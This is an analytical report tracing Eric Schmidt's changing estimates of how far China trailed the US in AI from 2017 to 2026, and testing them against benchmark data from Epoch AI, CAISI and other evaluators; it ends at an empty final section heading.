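# Eric Schmidt's 2024 estimate that the US led China in AI by two to three years

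## What did Schmidt claim in 2024, and on what grounds?

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, said that the United States was two or three years ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). By then he was an investor in AI companies and a prominent voice on AI policy in Washington. The size of the American lead mattered there because the US government had restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. But The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported that in November Schmidt told an audience at Harvard that the United States was falling behind.

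Schmidt made the original remark on 7 May 2024, in an interview with Caroline Hyde of Bloomberg Television on the sidelines of the AI Expo for National Competitiveness, a conference in Washington. Bloomberg's story was mostly about TikTok, but it also quoted him as putting America's lead over China at "two or three years probably", which he considered an eternity in his field (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*, 2024). The transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition* also includes the preceding sentence, in which he called the US "way ahead of China and everybody else" and said he expected that to continue for a while.

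Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* reported the same words as a remark to the expo itself, though its headline left out his "probably". The wording matches so closely that the two reports probably describe one statement. Schmidt may have said it twice, since he spoke at the expo that day on a geopolitics panel pictured in The Wire China's *What Happened At America's Own Military-Civil Fusion Fair* (2024).

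### Schmidt's stake in the question

Schmidt stayed at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, until 2020, ending as a technical adviser. From 2016 to 2020 he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, according to The Harvard Gazette's *A tech warning* (2023). Most relevant to the claim, he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and which published its final report in March 2021. He later summed up the report's main conclusion in a Hoover Institution interview, saying that America was "not yet ready to win" the coming competition in AI and that China was "following us closely".

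In October 2021 Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit whose stated mission is to strengthen America's "long-term competitiveness". He chairs SCSP and partly funds it, according to Bergengruen's *Eric Schmidt* (2024), and SCSP hosted the expo where he gave his estimate. He had also invested in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Bergengruen described him as a leading investor in D3, which backs Ukrainian military startups, and noted reports that he had quietly started a company to build AI-powered attack drones.

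All this gave Schmidt an interest in how large the American lead appeared to be. He wanted Washington to spend more on AI research, buy new military technology faster, and hold off on regulating AI companies. A ten-year lead would make the spending look unnecessary, while a lead that had already vanished would cast doubt on his view that the American approach was working. A lead of two or three years fits his policy aims because it suggests that the approach was working but that China could still catch up. That is a reason to ask for his evidence, but it doesn't by itself show that he was wrong. He also had access that few American commentators could match. He had accompanied Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, on Kissinger's last visit to President Xi Jinping, and he took part in informal talks with Chinese counterparts about the dangers of AI.

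### His estimates from 2017 to 2024

Schmidt had already put a number on the US lead before May 2024. In November 2017, while still chairman of Alphabet, he told a summit of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the lead would continue "over the next five years" and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly". Techyes' *Eric Schmidt says America needs to ‘get its act together’* (2017) reported the remark. Taken literally, his forecast meant the US lead would end in late 2022.

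On 23 February 2021, Schmidt told the Senate Armed Services Committee, as chair of the AI commission, that the US was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", and that the Chinese were "well ahead in areas like face recognition" (South China Morning Post, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt stresses ‘urgency’ in countering China on artificial intelligence*). His written testimony, in *Emerging Technologies and Defense* (Schmidt, 2021), gives no figure in years for AI in its survey of the competition, but it describes China as a peer in some areas of AI research and warns that it could overtake the US within a decade. The estimate of one or two years was his lowest for the American lead, and he gave it on the day he asked Congress for a 40 percent tax credit for chip factories and an extra $12 billion over five years for microelectronics.

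By September 2023 Schmidt's estimate had gone up. He had just made his first trip to China in three years, and he told TIME that in AI the Chinese were "two to three years behind" the United States. The interview was part of the magazine's first list of influential people in AI, which *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (Jacobs, 2023) introduced on 7 September. The gap may have widened, since between the two estimates OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the US had cut off China's supply of the best chips. The meaning of "AI" had also shifted. In 2023 it mostly meant systems that write and reason in language, while in 2021 it had still meant face recognition as much as anything else. Either change could explain the larger number, and Schmidt did not separate them.

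At Harvard in October 2023, Schmidt put China "a couple years behind", as The Harvard Gazette reported, and then predicted that "they're going to win". In the Bloomberg interview seven months later, he called much the same interval an eternity. A fortnight after that, on 21 May 2024, Noema published *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, a long conversation in which he called China "about two years behind the U.S." and remarked that two years "is not very far away". The Noema piece is an edited interview, and he may have given it some weeks before it was published.

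Schmidt's estimate barely changed from September 2023 to May 2024. To stay two years behind over those eight months, Chinese developers had to make eight months' worth of American progress. His ranges were too wide to show whether they did slightly better or slightly worse than that. His view of the eventual outcome varied more.

### Why he thought China was behind

Schmidt gave his reasons most fully to Noema, starting with chips. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These controls matter because developers have generally got more capable models by using more training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The time a training run takes is roughly its training compute divided by the product of the number of chips and the useful operations each chip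 performs per second. A company whose chips run at half the speed can therefore finish the same run in the same time with twice as many chips, but it will pay more for hardware and electricity and find it harder to make the chips work together.

This is why Schmidt called the controls "effectively a cost tax for Chinese development". He said they did not stop China from getting there but made the work harder and slower. He was more dramatic with Bloomberg, where Barinka and colleagues reported his view that China was struggling with a shortage of semiconductors but was ready to win if it could get the hardware. The two accounts are compatible, but they suggest different things about how safe the lead was, because a shortage protects the leader for as long as it lasts, while a tax works only against rivals who cannot or will not pay it.

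Second, investment in China was "not at the same level", he told Noema, "for reasons I don't fully understand". He knew of at least four large Chinese technology companies attempting large-scale training. He contrasted them with the makers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date), naming OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, and spoke of leading Western firms putting hundreds of billions into AI. Because he could not fully explain why Chinese companies were spending less, he had little basis for expecting them to continue doing so, and more spending would offset the added costs they faced.

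He also cited his latest visit, during which, he said, "essentially all of the work I saw" by Chinese teams built on Western open-source models. Most such models are more exactly called open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters. This is reasonable evidence of a lag, since a laboratory that builds on someone else's release is by definition following.

But the same fact is a reason to expect a short lag. A team that begins with a downloaded model skips the most expensive stage of the work and need not be much further behind the frontier than the best model available for download. Schmidt had told the senators in 2021 that anything invented in open-source AI "will immediately be adopted by China". The export controls of May 2024 did not close that route. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the US restricted the chips for training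 AI systems while exports of the models themselves remained entirely legal. Schmidt told Noema that he did not disagree with the chip policy but was "much more concerned about the proliferation of open source".

Schmidt gave two lesser reasons in the same interviews. At Harvard he said that Chinese developers were struggling to find enough Chinese-language text to train on, though they were working on it. He argued to Noema that generative AI would spread slowly in China because it threatened the Communist Party's control of information and it was unclear who would be punished when a model produced something forbidden. The second reason bears more on how widely people in China would use the technology than on how good the best Chinese model would be.

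Nearly everything on this list is an input to AI development, such as chips, money or data. Schmidt cited no test on which Chinese models scored worse than American ones and named no Chinese model. His estimate was a well-informed visitor's judgement, and he called it "my judgment" in TIME and "my estimate" in Noema.

### The conditions he attached

Schmidt thought the US could still lose its lead through its own mistakes. "We're the likely winner if we don't screw it up," Analytics India Magazine quoted him as saying, and his main concern was premature regulation. He gave Europe as an example, which he thought was "highly unlikely to be relevant" in AI because it had concentrated on rules. Bloomberg reported that he described the European Union's new AI framework as an impediment to innovation. He expected some American regulation within ten years because of potential harms, but thought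 the country was "okay" for the moment, with most American companies making voluntary safety commitments.

His argument about regulation is much looser than the one about chips. He did not say by how many months a given rule would shorten the lead, and Europe had other handicaps besides its rules. It is also the part of his case most closely tied to his interests as an investor. His earlier condition in TIME, "If we stop running, they will catch up," was broader and easier to accept.

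### What the number left open

Schmidt never specified what his estimate of two to three years measured. He spoke of "artificial intelligence" as a whole, although he had told the Senate in 2021 that China was ahead in face recognition, so a single figure must average over areas where the US leads and areas where China does. The context in 2024 suggests he meant large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Even for those, he did not say whether he was comparing each country's best model or its typical models, or whether he was counting systems that American companies had built but not yet released. Each of these choices could change the estimate by months.

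He was no clearer about how to turn a difference in quality into years. The nearest thing to a method appears in a written statement to the Senate, where Schmidt put the lag of "mid-tier" models behind frontier models at eighteen months to two years "in functionality", and concluded that one company's hottest discovery becomes broadly available around the world within a few years. That amounts to counting the time between the first appearance of a capability and its arrival elsewhere. (One can also ask how long the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level, which may give a different answer.)

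By this count, the May 2024 claim implied that the best Chinese models were about as good as the best American models from sometime between May 2021 and May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It also implied that, if the lag held, no Chinese developer would match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until March 2025 at the earliest.

The Senate statement also makes the China figure look less remarkable. If middling developers anywhere trailed the frontier by eighteen months to two years, Schmidt would have expected any competent follower to be about two years behind, with or without a chip shortage. Only the third year in his range needed an explanation specific to China.

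## When and why did he change his mind?

Schmidt withdrew his estimate in November 2024, two months before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. The release therefore did not cause him to change his mind. He called DeepSeek's rise "a turning point" eight days after the release, but he had already spent two months telling interviewers that the American lead was gone, or nearly gone.

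### The interviews of late 2024

In a November 2024 interview with Bloomberg, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*, Schmidt said he had believed China was "two to two and a half years behind us" and that he was "now wrong". He said Chinese companies had released language models in the previous couple of weeks that were "rivals of the best American ones", which he had never thought possible. It looked to him as if China had caught up or was very close behind.

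One of the two models he named was Qwen, from the e-commerce company Alibaba. The other appears in the transcript as "Hongyong", which matches no well-known model. He probably meant Hunyuan, from the Chinese internet company Tencent, which had released a large open-weight version in early November.

CNN (2024) broadcast an interview with Schmidt on 24 November. The host, Fareed Zakaria, who told viewers that he advises Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, asked how far ahead the United States was. Schmidt replied that he had put the lead at two years on the same programme two years earlier, but that "it looks like it's over". He said China had released three models in a month, all as powerful as the American ones. A few sentences later he said only that the Chinese were "very close".

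In PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), which aired on 13 December, Schmidt said his old estimate came from a trip to China with Kissinger "a year and a half ago", when he had become "quite convinced" that the country was about two years behind. He said Chinese models were now close to the top American ones, and that models in both countries were working at graduate level in mathematics and physics. Two days later, in ABC News' *Chinese AI technology has caught up at a ‘remarkable’ speed* (2024), he said China had caught up in the last six months. He called that speed "remarkable", and this time he named DeepSeek.

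DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November, before R1 was finished, and the preview may have strengthened Schmidt's new view. It is unlikely to have started the change, because he had already told an audience at Harvard on 18 November that the chip restrictions had stopped working.

In SCSP's *A Conversation with Dr. Eric Schmidt*, the first episode of a podcast that his own think tank made for the incoming Trump administration, he said the Chinese had been two years behind at the time of the Kissinger trip and were "now six months behind". In the same answer he said twice that they had caught up, so he seems to have used that phrase for a six-month lag as well as for a tie.

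The trip took place in July 2023, so the impression behind his estimate was about ten months old when he spoke to Bloomberg in May 2024. That helps explain his sudden reversal. If China really had been two years behind in June 2024 and six months behind in December, its developers would have made two years' worth of American progress in half a year. More likely, they had been closing the gap since 2023 and Schmidt noticed late.

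He was now responding to finished models, whereas in May he had argued mostly from chips, money and data. He still cited no test scores. His most concrete evidence came when he told SCSP that a company he was funding did its training on Chinese models because they were better than American ones. A young company that wants to train a model further will usually pick one it can download, so he was probably describing a comparison among open-weight models. Most of the strongest American models were closed.

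### Did he say that the United States was behind?

Reports of the Harvard talk disagree about Schmidt's position. Mao and Patel wrote in The Harvard Crimson, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*, that Schmidt had said the US was falling behind, and they referred to China's "newfound lead". Russia Matters' summary of the event, *AI in the Context of Great Power Competition* (2024), attributes a milder position to both Schmidt and his interviewer, the political scientist Graham Allison: the two countries are the AI superpowers, "they are close", and China is catching up rapidly.

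The milder version is more likely to be right. Mao and Patel quote no remark in which Schmidt says China is ahead. The closest is his comment to Allison that his next book would need a chapter on "how we screwed up in this area", but he might have said the same if the US had only lost its lead. He did not tell Bloomberg, CNN, PBS or ABC that China had overtaken the US. On PBS he predicted that the Chinese "will catch up", which suggests he did not think they were already ahead.

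The difference between a six-month American lead and a tie matters more given Schmidt's view of AI. He expected AI systems to begin doing AI research themselves, so that a company with a thousand human researchers could add a million artificial ones. Whoever reached that point first would start improving faster while the rival continued at the old speed. "Even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified," he said at Harvard. Yet he described the race both ways, apparently without being troubled by the difference.

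### How he explained the catch-up

Schmidt was less sure why it had happened. "We don't fully know," he said on CNN, before pointing to China's money and talent. At Harvard he talked about chips, subsidies and electricity.

On chips, he said that American officials had always known they could not contain software, because "it leaks", but had thought they could hold back hardware, "and it worked for a while". Chinese firms then appeared, he said, "to have been able to assemble enough chips to pull it off". He gave two accounts of how they did this. Mao and Patel report that he said Chinese companies had built powerful chips of their own, while he told SCSP there was "lots of evidence" that China had evaded the sanctions. Both could be true. Washington can answer smuggling with stricter enforcement, but it has no such remedy if Chinese factories can make the chips the laboratories need.

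His view of Chinese spending reversed between May and November. In May he told Noema that China was investing less than America. In November he said that the Chinese state subsidises and will "over-invest in key areas", which "we in America don't do". Russia Matters reports that the speakers compared this with Chinese policy on solar panels and batteries. Schmidt did not say whether the subsidies had grown since May or whether he had underestimated them before.

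He said China also had more electric power for training models. This is an advantage for a country that has the chips to use it. But China already had its engineers and plentiful electricity in May 2024, so neither can explain why his estimate changed in six months.

Schmidt mentioned a possible reason to SCSP that fits the timing better. He said Chinese developers had "largely taken" the 400-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, and that most of their gains had come from it. Meta released that model in July 2024, between his two estimates. In the spring, he had worried about developers using such a release as a shortcut. He qualified his point by noting that DeepSeek had recently built good models without using Llama.

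### From limiting open models to promoting them

Schmidt also changed his view of open models. In May 2024 he was more concerned about their spread than about chips. He later told SCSP that until about three months earlier he had still expected their proliferation to be the big question, but that DeepSeek's work suggested China could compete "with or without open source".

Two arguments had always supported caution about open models: rivals would copy them, and people would misuse them. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the parameters can remove that training fairly easily. DeepSeek weakened only the argument about copying, and Schmidt repeated the one about misuse in the same conversation.

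On 28 January 2025, after the release of R1, Schmidt and the AI researcher Dhaval Adjodah published an op-ed in The Washington Post. According to *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, they argued that China's ability to compete with the big American companies using fewer resources showed that the US needed to do more open-source work. They also called for more investment in AI infrastructure, including Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners had announced the week before, and urged the leading laboratories to share their training methods.

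The last request is the most surprising, because Schmidt had told the Senate in 2021 that China would immediately adopt anything invented in open-source AI, and Chinese developers can read published training methods as easily as Americans can. The advice makes sense if American developers would gain more from one another's methods than Chinese developers would, or if Chinese developers already knew most of what mattered, and after R1 he could reasonably think either.

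He gave another reason at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February. He told the Financial Times that most leading American models were closed and that, unless this changed, "China will ultimately become the open-source leader". Benzinga's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns If West Doesn't Get Its Act Together* reports his fear that Western universities would be unable to afford proprietary models, which would hold back science. But he argued for a mixture of open and closed models, and thought Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was being "a little too quick" in saying his company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source.

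By November 2025 Schmidt was mainly concerned about who would use the models. According to the investment site TipRanks (2025), he said on a podcast that free Chinese models might become the global standard because many governments and businesses would choose them to save money. This commercial and political concern would apply even if the best American models stayed well ahead.

### His statements in 2025 and 2026

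In March 2025 Schmidt co-wrote a paper that warned against treating AI as an all-or-nothing race for dominance (Fortune, 2025). But the following month he told the investor Ameer Haj-Ali, in an online talk reported by Benzinga, that China would win unless the US got its act together. He said DeepSeek's success had led the Chinese government to make AI another national priority and spend billions on it. At Harvard in 2023 he had also predicted that China would win, when he thought it was a couple of years behind, so his April warning is weak evidence of how large he thought the gap was.

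Later that year he became more doubtful that the two countries were pursuing the same goal. Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (2025) summarised a September talk in which he said that the chip controls had slowed China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking in all areas, but that Chinese companies were very good at putting AI to practical use. In November 2024, he had described the controls as failing.

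He developed the distinction that December in an essay for TIME, *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2025). He wrote that American laboratories "continue to lead" the push towards general intelligence, while China was betting on wide adoption, with a target of 90 percent integration across key sectors by 2030. He cited a poll in which 60 percent of Chinese employees said they used AI at least weekly, against 37 percent of American workers. He concluded that America's greatest risk was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". According to Chang, in *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*, he also spoke at Harvard again around that time and said that China might fall behind because its companies had limited access to funding. His emphasis had plainly shifted since a year earlier, when he had presented Chinese spending as an advantage at the same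 school, although state subsidies and private capital are different things.

The date of his next figure for the gap is uncertain. *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site ITHome, covered a video in which he said that the latest analysis put China less than six months behind, which "in our world" amounted to nanoseconds. He praised Chinese engineers for building top models on weaker hardware and said he liked having a real competitor. He disliked China's promotion of open-source AI because it put the technology beyond the control of America or anyone else. ITHome said the video was from SCSP's AI Expo in May 2026 but also called that event the second expo. He gave his original estimate at the first, in May 2024, and the second took place in 2025, so one of the two details must be wrong.

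In the video, he recalled thinking a year earlier that the gap was one to two years. That doesn't fit either date, because a year before the 2025 expo he was saying two or three years, and a year before the 2026 expo he had long since replaced that estimate.

Schmidt gave his most recent estimate on 22 October 2026 at the Masters of Scale Summit in San Francisco, where he said that the gap was about six months, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He thought China had the advantage in model cost and deployment speed, and predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models. He also said that China was not America's enemy and that the two should cooperate, though in December 2024 he had told PBS there was "just no scenario" for developing the technology jointly.

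At the summit, too, he said the gap had narrowed, and that it had been one to two years only a year or two earlier. That range matches what he told the Senate in 2021 but is lower than the two or three years he claimed in May 2024. This account also makes the narrowing look more recent than his earlier statements do. He had already told SCSP before Trump's inauguration in January 2025 that the gap was six months, so by his own numbers it narrowed sharply in 2024 and then stayed about the same for nearly two years.

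## How far behind were Chinese models on benchmarks?

Several organisations have tested most of the leading Chinese and American models on the same benchmarks, so Schmidt's figures can be checked. On the broadest comparison, China's best language model was about 14 months behind in May 2024. Since that autumn, the lag has usually been about half a year.

### Two ways to count the lag

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes the backward-looking lag (how long ago the leader first had the follower's present capability) from the forward-looking lag (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's). The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. If the leader stalls for a year while the follower keeps improving, the backward-looking lag can be long even when the follower is about to catch up.

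The forward-looking lag normally requires a forecast, but enough time has passed since Schmidt's May 2024 claim to measure it directly. If his estimate was right, China's best model at the time should have been level with American models from 2021 or 2022, and Chinese developers should have needed until between May 2026 and May 2027 to match the best American models of May 2024.

### How the ECI puts models on one scale

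Both tests require comparing models released years apart, which have rarely been evaluated on the same benchmarks because a benchmark that was hard in 2023 is too easy to separate the models of 2026. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to grade students who answer different questions. Each model has one unknown capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50 percent. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. A model doesn't need a result on every benchmark, and a good result on a hard one counts for more.

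The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch adds results, so unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use the data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026.

### The two tests applied

Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap was the one that applied when Schmidt gave his Bloomberg interview on 7 May 2024. It ran from the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to the release of DeepSeek-V2 on the day of the interview.

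Epoch treats two models as equal if they are within one point, so DeepSeek-V2, at 0.2 points below GPT-4, counted as a match. In the September 2026 data, DeepSeek-V2 is 1.6 points below GPT-4, and the first Chinese model to come within a point is Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released a month after DeepSeek-V2. That would make the longest lag nearly 15 months.

The ECI data start in January 2023, so they contain no American models from 2021 or 2022 in their original form. But Epoch's 90 percent interval for DeepSeek-V2 runs from 119.0 to 127.1, and even the bottom of that range is above every score for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose first version appeared with ChatGPT in November 2022. The lag was therefore at most about 17 months, so Schmidt's two-year minimum fails the backward-looking test, though by months rather than years.

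Schmidt's estimate fails the forward-looking test much more badly. It implied that Chinese models would not catch up with the American models of the time until at least May 2026. The best American model on the day he spoke was GPT-4 Turbo, at 127.6, and OpenAI released GPT-4o, at 128.8, six days later. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed both about four months later, on 19 September 2024, with 129.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, is a slightly harder target. DeepSeek-V3 was the first Chinese model to pass it, scoring 133.1 on its release six months after Sonnet, on 26 December 2024. These margins are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but R1 removed any doubt in January 2025 that Chinese models had passed these American ones.

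The forward-looking lag was much shorter because the American frontier rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 therefore trailed by only three points, even though it was 14 months behind. Measuring the gap in months made China seem further from catching up than it was.

### The lag since 2024

A lag can be estimated even when no two models have the same score. R1, for example, came out on 20 January 2025 and scores 139.7. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. These were o1-preview (135.8) and o1-mini (136.6). The full o1 (142.7) followed on 17 December. R1's score is between those of o1-mini and o1, so its lag was between about one month and a little over four months. A straight line between those two models reaches R1's score at the end of October, which gives a lag of just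 under three months.

The same calculation for other leading Chinese models gives the following:

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Last US frontier model passed | Next US frontier model ahead | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-3.5 (Nov 2022) | GPT-4 (Mar 2023) | 14–17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 129.1 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024) | 3–4 |
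| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 133.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 2024) | o1-mini (Sep 2024) | 3–6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini (Sep 2024) | o1 (Dec 2024) | 1–4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro (Jun 2025) | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 6–8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro (Oct 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | 5–6 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex (Feb 2026) | GPT-5.4 Pro (Mar 2026) | 4–5 |

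These lags are measured on the day each Chinese model was released, when they are shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. For example, just before the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was by then nine months old. This is partly why Epoch's average of seven months is higher than most of the figures in the table.

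The lag in points has not shrunk in the same way. Kimi K3 was about five points behind the best American model at its release, while DeepSeek-V2 had been three points behind. Five points now takes less time to cover, because the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, up from six a year before them.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Most of the benchmarks behind the ECI are public, so developers can train for them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, also uses tests that developers have not seen. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newly released open-weight model. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about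 two months old.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. The two held-out benchmarks were PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
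| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

Like Epoch, CAISI combined the results into a single capability score using a version of item response theory. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260. Every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

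There are reasonable objections to this kind of test. Outsiders cannot check the questions in PortBench, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls and so has some interest in the result. A tester could also pick benchmarks on which a Chinese model does badly. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in how it had set up the model.

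Even with the suite fixed in advance, the estimated lag depends on how much each test counts. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, but cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. The three tests with the widest gaps (those two and PortBench) therefore make up a third of the list but carry half the weight. Another equally defensible weighting would give a shorter lag.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pattern as DeepSeek, with 73 percent on SWE-Bench Verified and 41 percent on PortBench. DeepSeek's poor result on PortBench is therefore not proof that it had trained for the public tests. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from middling ones.

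The ECI supports CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The model scores 149.2, just under GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but it may not have been China's best at the time. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and that model scores nearly two points higher on the ECI. Although the uncertainty ranges overlap, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives the same order on a separate index, with Kimi K2.6 at 54, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52 and GPT-5.5 at 60. China's lag was therefore probably a couple of months shorter than CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek.

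### Why the measures disagree

Estimates of the gap varied most for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ranked it third in the world on its Intelligence Index. Using that index, scaling01 calculated that it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

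The same analyst estimated the model's ECI score at 155.5, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Epoch has since measured the score at 157.3, but the range is unchanged because the new score still falls between those of the same two American models.

The gap was larger in cybersecurity. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the tested versions are not the ones available to the public.

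Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included no cybersecurity and little serious mathematics. Chinese developers have concentrated on, or at least done best at, the skills that popular rankings reward. The pattern was already visible before Kimi K3, when CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. The model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1 percent to 91.8 percent, but scored 40.0 percent on a cybersecurity benchmark where GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent.

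Percentages can also mislead because they can't be converted into time without knowing how fast scores are rising. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the lead of the best American model over the best Chinese one at 2.7 percent, which sounds like a tie. On the ECI, though, DeepSeek-V2 was 14 months behind the best American model in May 2024, when its score was only 2.4 percent lower. Kimi K3 was four or five months behind in July 2026, when its score was 3.2 percent lower.

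The lag also depends on whether it is counted forward or backward. Extending the trends on the ECI, scaling01 expected that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, until March 2027. That is a forward-looking lag of 11 months, about twice the backward-looking one. In 2024 the forward-looking lag was the shorter of the two. The forecast depends on its trend lines, though, and those on the Artificial Analysis index imply that China will take the lead in late 2027.

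### Unreleased models and distillation

All these comparisons measure from the date a company releases a model, and American companies sometimes hold back their best models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but did not release it until April 2025. The first Chinese model to pass it on the ECI was Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. That was nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement, although the version OpenAI released may not have been the one it first described. Similarly, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

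Chinese companies also finish their models some time before releasing them, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays should be added to the lag. Scaling01 suggested that more thorough safety testing in America might add about a month.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, a category that includes nearly all the leading Chinese models, trailed closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its method favors open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 percent of statistical resamplings. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch says its figures may still understate the lag because of unreleased models and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

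Another problem is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one or using the stronger one to grade its answers. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing large-scale distillation of its models to Chinese laboratories. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much it helped. Scaling01 noted that Chinese scores had risen faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, but added that this could also be because catching up is easier than going first.

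A model that learned from Claude can still do what the tests require, so distillation doesn't make the measured lag wrong. But a developer that depends on the outputs of American models will find it hard to overtake them, and could fall further behind if American companies managed to cut off its access.

### The latest figures

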